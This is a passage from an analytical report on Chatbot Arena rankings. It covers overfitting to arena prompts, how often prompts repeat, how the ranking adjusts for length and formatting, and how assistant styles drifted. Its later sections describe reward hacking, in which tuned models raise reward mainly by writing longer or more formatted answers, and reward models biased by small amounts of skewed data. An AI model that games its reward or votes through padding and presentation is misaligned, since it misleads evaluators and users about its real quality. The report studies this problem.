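A cleaner experiment would have one model write new answers to the prompts in both pools. If the copy trained on arena prompts still won more often on Arena-Hard, the prompts would be the likely reason. Testing the copies on open-ended prompts from other sources would show whether the gain was specific to the Arena.

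The MMLU results don't settle that question. In the body of the paper, Singh and colleagues describe "a clear divergence" between the rising arena results and the slightly falling MMLU scores. In an appendix, they call the three MMLU scores "very similar", which is the better description. The copy with 70% arena data scored only 0.6 points below the copy with none, while the copy with 30% scored 2.1 points below it. If arena data were steadily damaging the model's general knowledge, the copy with the most arena data should have done worst. The dip at 30% may just be variation between training runs.

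A multiple-choice exam is also a poor way to detect lost generality after this kind of training. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, and brief fine-tuning usually changes that knowledge little. The model only has to choose among four options, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it can summarize a long report or keep to a requested format. It could have become worse at both, or better at all kinds of open-ended questions, and still score about 66%.

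Tests of instruction following, mathematics, code and less common languages would have been more informative. Cohere's own data, which covered these skills, fell from 100% to 30% of the training data, so any loss would most likely appear there.

Singh and colleagues define overfitting as doing well on familiar examples and worse on unfamiliar ones. Their experiment gives good evidence that the model did well on familiar examples, but very little that it did worse on unfamiliar ones. A gain limited to the Arena would make the ranking misleading even if the model had become no worse at anything else.

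In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues still report the 112% gain and conclude that models overfit to the Arena. They removed the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI, calling Meta, for example, "one provider". In their conference slides, they present the experiment under the heading of "overfitting risk", which fits the evidence better than that conclusion.

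### How often prompts repeat

Memorizing prompts helps a model only if users repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January, users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word.

Cohere's own testing may have contributed to the peak in March, when it had several private variants on the site. Whenever a battle paired two of its models, its API would have received the same prompt twice.

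Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, published in April 2025, is more reassuring. It covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts were unlike any from an earlier day.

The two studies defined a repeat differently. Both measured how similar prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Singh and colleagues required a similarity above 0.95, while the Arena accepted 0.7, a threshold it chose by reading examples and deciding when two prompts were requests for the same thing.

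| Study | What counts as a repeat | Compared with | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Identical text | One other month | 7.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Similarity above 0.95 | One other month | 9% |
| Arena | Similarity of at least 0.7 | All earlier days | about 25% |
| Arena | Similarity of at least 0.7 | All earlier prompts, including the same day's | 35% |

The Arena found more repetition between days than its critics found between December and January, mainly because it defined repetition more loosely and compared each prompt with a longer history. The two studies also used different software to represent meaning, so a similarity of 0.7 in one may not be equivalent to 0.7 in the other.

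The 20.1% figure is high partly because it includes repeats within the same month. Many users paste one prompt into several battles to see more models answer it. In the Arena's data, 60% of same-day duplicates came from users repeating their own prompts, and discarding these raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Such repeats raise the duplicate count but give a developer little help with next month's questions.

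Greetings are another common source of repeats. Variations of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the prompts in the Arena's study. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the Arena reduces their influence by removing excess copies before it calculates the ranking.

Repeated prompts made little difference to a model's win rate in the one case where the Arena published a direct check. In LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), about 9% of the 7,327 prompts from Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and removing them did not significantly change Llama 3's win rate.

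Memorization could still matter near the top of the leaderboard. If 7% of next month's prompts were repeats, and a developer raised its model's win rate on them from 50% to 70%, the model's overall win rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points. That would add about 10 points to its Arena score, more than the 7 points separating first and second place in November 2026. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the Arena removes the most common repeats and even a perfect answer to a simple prompt like "hello" doesn't win many votes.

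Arena found that users like to try well-known trick questions on new models, such as which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.8. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of prompts that had not been asked before fell sharply, and many users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". This timing is useful to developers, who can predict that a new model will face these questions while collecting its first votes.

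Memorizing questions from other widely used benchmarks gives a model little advantage with arena voters, because fewer than 1% of arena prompts resembled those questions.

The 75% of prompts that are new offer little protection against a model that has adapted to the mix of requests. A request to fix a different Python program counts as new, but a model trained on thousands of similar requests is well prepared for it.

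### What arena users ask

Users ask the Arena for help with code much more often than with mathematics. These are the shares that LMArena reported for prompts on the redesigned site between late May and late July 2025:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Conversations with several turns | 17.8% |
| Long prompts | 13.5% |
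| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The categories overlap, so a long, difficult coding question counts three times. LMArena counted only the first vote in each session so that one person's long conversation would not have too much influence.

The mix of prompts changes over time, though some of the apparent change comes from how the Arena sorts them. The share labelled as instruction following fell in 2025, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter AI classifier. LMArena also reported a substantial rise in hard prompts. Some of that rise may also come from the switch, because the new classifier found 60% of the hard prompts in a test set, compared with 49% for the old one.

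The change in languages is clearer. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

For the months after August 2024, Singh and colleagues relied on battles involving Cohere's models, so their figures for individual languages then are less certain. But LMArena also found that only slightly more than half of its prompts in mid-2025 were in English.

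A developer with recent prompts can see such a shift and add more Russian training data before its rivals do. Russian speakers benefit, and it would be strange to call this cheating. But the model's overall rank will then rise partly because of its Russian, and readers who use only English will see that same higher rank.

Changes in the mix of tasks can reorder models even when nobody trains on arena data. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D lost 90% of its battles with model B on the first task but won 80% of them on the second. Halfway through the simulation, the second task became more common. The final ranking was completely different when they retired D before that change than when D kept competing.

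Real models have uneven strengths too. LMSYS found that Llama 3 70B did worse against top models on logic puzzles and mathematical word problems with a definite answer. Its score would have been lower if users had asked more of these questions.

Arena users may not be representative of LLM users in general, although the LMArena team said in an earlier version of its policy that it believed an open site would attract people who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users". People choose to visit the Arena, and many come to compare chatbots. Someone with confidential medical records or an unpublished contract has good reason to stay away, because the site can share prompts with AI companies.

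Singh and colleagues add that arena users are disproportionately software developers, who may ask more puzzle and mathematics questions than other people. They cite a topic count of the 33,000 battles released in 2023, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. When they wrote, the Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. Users could paste in a short article but not a long report, which is another reason Llama 4 Maverick's weakness with long texts probably lost it few votes.

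Demanding professional questions are also a small part of the data. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) summarizes a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, who looked for expert-level prompts in battles between the 25 strongest models. He started with nearly 6 million prompts and ended up with about 40,000. Limiting the search to strong models removed many prompts, so this share understates how often experts use the site.

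Gostev measured how often users voted that both answers were bad. In battles between top models, this rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models arrived to about 9% in the latest period he covered. The rate for mathematics started at 25–27% and fell a great deal. It fell less for creative writing and for expert questions about medicine, finance and law.

Mathematics improved more than creative writing, although it accounts for fewer prompts. This suggests that developers were not mainly fitting their models to the arena's mix of prompts, which might have improved the most common topics fastest. Mathematics more likely improved faster because developers can check answers automatically and so train on them more effectively. Gostev suggests that developers may have given less attention to medicine, finance and law in training. He also warns that users have begun to ask harder questions, which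 can hide progress.

Many people now also use AI for work that doesn't fit into a chat. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It explained that the range of tasks had "greatly expanded". A developer that tunes its model to the text arena's prompts is therefore preparing it for a shrinking share of what people ask AI to do.

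## How length, formatting and tone sway votes, and how the ranking adjusts for them

An answer can win votes by its presentation as well as its content. Suppose both models give the tenant the same correct advice about the deposit, one in a short paragraph and the other in a full page with headings and bold text. If voters tend to choose the page, the model that writes pages will rise in the ranking even though its advice is no better. Style control, which the Arena introduced in August 2024, estimates how much length and formatting add to a model's score and produces a second ranking with that estimated effect removed.

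### Adding style to the rating formula

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the strengths of the two models alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four features of the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins:

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = (a − b) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

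Here a and b are the models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each coefficient c measures how much that difference affects the vote. The ranking method estimates the coefficients and the strengths together, from the same votes. The strengths then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS measures the difference in length relative to the total:

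(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A's answer has 500 tokens and B's has 250, the difference divided by the total is 250/750, or one third. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also give one third, but answers of 520 and 500 give only 0.02, so the same 20-token difference counts for much less when both answers are long.

LMSYS then divides the result by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from battle to battle, so one unit of z is one standard deviation. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's odds of winning are therefore e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. That is a 56% chance, the same as a 43-point lead on the leaderboard would give.

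The extra length an answer needs to gain those 43 points depends on the standard deviation. An answer twice as long as its rival gains all 43 if the standard deviation is one third, and 29 if it is one half. Either is a large advantage on a leaderboard where 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

The method builds on AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a similar formula to the judge's verdicts and used it to predict its verdicts on answers of equal length. This raised the test's correlation with the Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Because the Arena did not yet adjust for length, the rise suggests that the AI judge had favoured long answers more than Arena voters did.

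### The first adjusted ranking

Length had by far the largest coefficient in August 2024. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, worth only 3 to 5 points per standard deviation. But long answers usually have more formatting too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

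These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models share a rank because their margins of error overlap. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o-mini fell five. Both are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' main models. Many users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, and style control seemed to explain both. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. ChatGPT-4o-latest was first with or without the adjustment.

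Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, although length had the larger coefficient. A model's gain or loss also depends on how its answers differ from its rivals' answers, and Claude 3 Opus probably used unusually little formatting.

### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, new models on the Arena had become noticeably more expressive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji count to the ranking formula. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assign one of five tones to the chatbot's side of each conversation, ignoring how cheerful or gloomy the topic was.

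| Tone | Coefficient | Win rate against neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred the model that complied.

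Length was still the most important feature, with a coefficient of 0.238. When the adjustment included tone, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more neutral style, rose. Maverick used many emoji, but the coefficient for emoji was only −0.004, which suggests that the emoji themselves did little to win it votes.

The 64% win rate exaggerates the effect of enthusiasm. It corresponds to a lead of 98 points, far more than the tone coefficients can explain. Even on the generous assumption that going from neutral to very positive moves both tone features by three standard deviations, the predicted win rate between otherwise equal answers is only 54%. Most of the remaining advantage probably comes from other differences, since the enthusiastic answers may also have been longer or come from newer and better models.

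### What the Arena has changed since

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* copied the method for its own site, using only the original four features, without tone or emoji. Anyone can run the calculation, because LMArena has published its ranking code, including the style adjustment, under an open-source licence.

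The Arena does not assume that one adjustment suits every kind of task. When it added new models to its web search leaderboard in August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes differently there, so it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for that leaderboard while it studied the problem.

In May 2026 Arena added two terms that have nothing to do with style. They correct for biases in the battles that it creates from ordinary one-model chats:

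log-odds of the left model = (strength difference) + (style terms) + p + s

The term p is a constant bonus for the left-hand answer in these battles. The term s adjusts for a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena estimates both from the votes, along with the other parameters, and uses them for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

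If the Arena assigns sides at random, the bias toward the left would largely cancel out without a correction, since every model appears on the left about half the time. The company bias would remain, because companies whose models attract the most one-model chats would benefit most often. It is also harder to interpret, since someone who chose to chat with a Google model may like how Google's models write, and the correction removes that real preference along with any unfair advantage.

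Voters don't always favor the model on the left. On compar:IA, the French government's arena, the left-hand model won 49.9% of the battles that had a winner.

### Estimates from other arenas

Scale AI runs a competing leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. Users of its chat application occasionally see a second answer and choose between the two. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

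Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that they may have associated the wait with more careful thought. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found nearly the opposite in Arena votes. Among models with similar benchmark scores, voters liked reasoning models less, which Caoui attributes to their slowness. Scale's evidence is more direct because it measured each answer's loading time, but slower answers could also be better in ways that neither study measured.

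*RSI Arena* provides the closest comparison with the Arena's own estimates, because its researchers used the same four features on the same scale. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model, then let people vote on the models in two rounds, in October 2026:

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
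| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. Its share rose from 57% when it was only slightly longer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But the length coefficient in that round was too uncertain to rule out zero, because lists and bold text could explain much of the same pattern. Bold text seemed to matter in the first round but not in the second. With only 795 and 1,096 votes in the two rounds, the method can show that voters liked long, formatted answers but can't reliably identify which feature they liked.

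In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They measured only what the models had written by the time of each vote. One standard deviation more headers went with 22% higher odds of winning when headers were analyzed alone, but 9% higher odds when other kinds of formatting were included.

When Zilinskas and colleagues included everything they had measured, bold text and variety of vocabulary held up best. Each standard deviation of bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into a 52.6% chance. The increase was 17% for variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50, and 8% for length. These figures are not directly comparable with the Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between the two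 answers rather than the relative difference.

Varied vocabulary may reflect better writing or more specific detail, and is unlikely to be decoration in the way that bold text can be. The Arena's ranking doesn't adjust for it, so a model keeps any votes it gains by using a varied vocabulary.

Caoui found that voters on the Arena preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Chen and colleagues used a different method and got a consistent result for tone.

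An independent analysis by Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts which response wins. It used about 98,000 battles from the Arena's 140,000-battle release and eleven simple measures, such as word count, bullet points and hedging. Given a random winning battle and a random losing one, the resulting formula ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure of sycophancy made no detectable difference.

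When the two models had similar overall win rates, style predicted the result only 58.5% of the time by the same measure. That leaves most of the outcome unexplained, so Liu goes too far in concluding that formatting decides battles between evenly matched models and in calling the top of the leaderboard a "beauty pageant". Style did predict results better than the models' win rates, which scored 53%, but Liu had selected these battles because the win rates were nearly equal. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, factual accuracy mattered more than any feature of style.

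### Why longer answers win

All of these estimates come from answers that models happened to write, and a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in more than length. In LMSYS's example, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to get it right. If it wins because it is right, the formula may still attribute part of the win to length and lower the model's score.

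Refusals probably cause a similar error. Models often decline a request in a sentence or two, and Movva and colleagues found that refusals do very badly with arena voters. When these short answers lose, they raise the length coefficient, even though voters were reacting to the refusal. The Arena could separate the effects of length and refusal by adding refusals to the formula, and in 2024 LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible feature.

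In *RSI Arena*, style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten trained models from 365 points to 208. The worst model gained 91 points, though it stayed last. More than a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, or about two lines of text. Some of those must have been too short to be useful, and an adjustment that treats shortness as style makes such a model look better than it is.

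In other cases, formatting is clearly a poor guide to ability. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the API, where Scale had not instructed them to use formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. A one-line instruction might have had much the same effect, so it makes sense not to count the missing formatting against the model.

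Length can also win votes without making an answer better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that, in comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were consistently longer, but higher preference ratings went with lower scores on the qualities that matter most for patient safety. Length is therefore an unreliable sign of quality, at least in medicine, where omissions can be hard to spot.

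### Experiments that change only the style

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing an answer's presentation but not its content and randomly assigning which version each voter sees. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

The effect of formatting on votes would be fairly easy to test, because a program can remove the bold and heading markup from an answer without changing its words. The effect of length is harder to test, because cutting an answer in half also removes some of its content. An experimenter can pad an answer with empty phrases, but that tests only whether people like padding.

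Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers, and people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions overall. This is some evidence that long answers win on the Arena because of their content rather than their length, but the judges were not Arena voters.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, though with AI judges. The researchers randomly picked one of two answers and altered its list of references, leaving the text unchanged. They gave the sources future dates or incorrect past dates, or scrambled the words in the titles. Each change made all four judges less likely to prefer the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points.

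The references are part of an answer's content as well as its appearance, so the experiment mainly shows that the judges noticed obvious errors in them. It also cannot replace a test with arena voters, because people in the same study strongly disliked some features of citations that did not bother the AI judges.

### One adjustment for every prompt

The Arena's formula applies the same length coefficient to a request for a haiku as to one for a business plan, but voters' tastes vary with the kind of request. Caoui found that arena voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Formatting helped most in practical advice and in answers to requests for information.

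In the French votes, the link between bold text and winning also varied by task. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning when users asked for advice and 27% higher odds when they wanted an explanation. For translations, which rarely need emphasis that the original text lacks, the odds were an estimated 12% lower, though this could be chance.

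Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. Controlling for all the other features, it was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after one message, but only 3% higher odds after several. After several messages, users have more to judge the models by than layout. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

The effect of length also seems to level off. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were short and 6% when they were long. Their measure exaggerates this contrast, because 200 extra tokens triple the length of a 100-token answer but add just 10% to a 2,000-token one. The Arena accounts for this by measuring length differences in relative terms, but its adjustment still assumes that doubling a long answer helps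 as much as doubling a short one.

If that assumption is wrong, the adjustment will be too large for some models and too small for others. Suppose voters prefer answers of 400 tokens to answers of 200 but do not care whether an answer has 800 or 1,600. The adjustment will then deduct too many points from a model that usually writes 1,600 tokens, because some of that length won it no votes. It will deduct too few from a model that gains votes by writing 400 tokens instead of 200.

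The problem could be worst at the top of the leaderboard. In Liu's analysis, the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller in battles between evenly matched models than in the most uneven ones. If the Arena's coefficient fell by as much, the right adjustment for a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its close rivals' would be about 10 points instead of 43. The real drop is probably smaller, because Liu did not account for which models wrote the answers, and part of the effect of word count in uneven battles came from stronger models writing more.

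### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

On the live compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. This does not show that the adjustment works in general. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that is because other evidence leads them to expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings from their own data with seven ability tests that don't depend on votes, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better with all seven than the ranking adjusted for formatting did. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking and 0.70 for the adjusted one. The differences are small enough that they could be due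 to chance, and the 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Still, if formatting had mainly been hiding the models' true abilities, removing its influence should have improved the agreement.

The first round of *RSI Arena* gives much the same result. Human ratings correlated with progress on benchmarks at 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after. A comparison of only ten models could easily miss a modest improvement.

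On compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, and some of that relationship remained after the adjustment. One explanation is that good models also tend to format their answers well. If so, adjusting for formatting may remove some evidence of ability along with the bias.

Good presentation also has value in itself, since a clear layout can save a reader time. Caoui estimates that the average user's benefit from chat models grew by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and that 61% of that growth came from more capable models. The rest came from features of the text such as tone, readability and formatting. For practical advice, those features accounted for almost half of the growth.

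Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. If a model's two ranks are far apart, readers can infer that its position depends heavily on how it presents its answers, but they can't tell which rank is closer to its real quality.

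## Whether assistants have drifted toward longer, formatted and enthusiastic answers

Arena voters tend to choose long, formatted answers, which gives developers a reason to make their models write that way. Assistants' style has changed since 2024, but in different directions at different companies, and the answers from OpenAI's models became much shorter and plainer in late 2025. Arena votes may have caused some of these changes, but so may several other things developers train on.

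### Old and new models on the same prompts

The average length of answers on the Arena is a poor measure of how models have changed, because users' questions change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that never changed. Even though the models were fixed, they ran a separate check on those whose answer length had stayed stable.

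A better method is to give every model the same prompts. Findeis and colleagues did this with 500 English arena prompts from the summer of 2024. They compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4o's November 2024 version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which answer showed more of each trait. A positive score means that the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did:

| Model | Longer | More structured | More bold and italics | More enthusiastic | Compliments the user |
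|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
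| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Only Claude's answers became steadily more formatted, and they hardly grew longer after Sonnet 4. Answers from OpenAI's models first gained length and formatting, then lost far more than they had gained. GPT-5.1-Chat wrote a shorter answer than GPT-4o to at least 85% of the prompts. Gemini's answers stayed long and heavily formatted, but most of their extra enthusiasm and compliments disappeared.

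The scores show how often one answer was longer, but not by how many words. They also depend on an AI annotator from Google. When Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the Gemini answers instead, the scores were similar for length and somewhat higher for enthusiasm, but its labels also showed a sharp fall in enthusiasm after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?" It counted the characters each model wrote beyond a minimal answer, ignoring formatting marks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the most concise, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2.

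Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the trend could easily be chance. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Kimi K2, from September 2025, was the second most concise model.

The trend is much steeper on benchmark questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Many benchmark questions are difficult, and models often do better on them by writing out their working. The figure for reasoning models also probably includes text that users never read, so these estimates don't show that replies to everyday questions have grown at a similar rate.

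### Fewer emoji, less warmth, then more

OpenAI listed "Fewer emojis" among the changes in its March 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the updated model reached second place on the Arena, as Willison noted at the time. Nine days later, Meta announced that an emoji-heavy experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place. Models could evidently rank high with or without heavy emoji use.

Emoji were still common in ChatGPT. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites a Washington Post study that found emoji in 70% of more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025. The figure covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether emoji were becoming more common.

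Chen and colleagues noted in April 2025 that new models seemed more expressive, but they did not measure the change. Later that year, OpenAI's users complained of the opposite change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 came out in August, many users felt it had lost the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In October he promised a version with a personality closer to GPT-4o's, which would use many emoji or act like a friend only if the user wanted that.

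The tests on fixed prompts don't match these complaints well. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat was friendlier than GPT-4o (0.26), GPT-5.1-Chat was less friendly (−0.18), and GPT-5.3-Chat was friendlier again (0.14). One possible reason for the mismatch is that the tests used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the users missed a later version. Tests with single prompts also can't measure rapport that builds over months.

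OpenAI's plainer formatting lasted longer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 used no headings, lists or bold text in about 10,000 words, even without an instruction to avoid them. The model may still format other kinds of answer. When asked for plain prose, eleven of the twelve models tested, from five companies, dropped such formatting entirely and the twelfth kept only traces, so heavy formatting is a default that developers and users can change.

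A model can lose votes by writing plainly. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed, GPT-5.3 ranked 45th before they adjusted for formatting and 27th afterwards. The same adjustment moved Mistral Large, a heavily formatted model from December 2025, from third to 24th. If French voters are typical in this respect, OpenAI has been losing votes because of its concise style. It may have had other reasons to keep answers short, since each word takes computing time and some customers dislike long answers.

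### How preference tuning makes answers longer

A reward model can exaggerate people's mild preference for long answers, as it can with lists. A chat model can then often raise its reward more easily by writing more than by improving the content.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. The experiment is now historical: it used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and no arena votes. Singhal and colleagues trained on three kinds of comparison:

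- WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions.
- Stack has answers from a technical forum, ranked by users' upvotes.
- RLCD has artificial pairs in which a language model was told to write one good answer and one bad one.

One study grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in 20-token ranges, and calculated how much the average reward rose within each group. If the model had learned to write better answers, rewards should have risen even among answers of similar length. Any further increase in the overall average reward came from the model writing longer answers, which scored higher.

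As a second test, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, whatever either of them says. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original:

| Data | Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
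|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. In all three cases, AI judges rated models trained on length alone about as highly as models trained with a reward model.

Those judges may have favoured length themselves, but that does not fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, it won only 48% of the time, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens and those from the model trained on length averaged 118. Training for length had therefore changed more than the length of the answers. They suggest that the penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to write longer answers by being more descriptive.

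They also tried to stop answers from getting longer. Tripling that penalty cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges then preferred the normally trained model. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the reward model's length bias, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had learned little about those answers except that people chose the longer one.

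Later evidence suggests that length matters less when the reward model is better. In the tuning experiment by Frick and colleagues, the best model kept most of its gain with arena voters after style control. But the bias remains, since the newer reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often disagreed with people about padded answers, even after retraining.

### How little biased data it takes

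Formatting can spread in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 comparisons and removed every answer with the kind of formatting they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won, trained a reward model, and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model chose the list | Reward model chose bold text |
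|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 77.5% | 88% |

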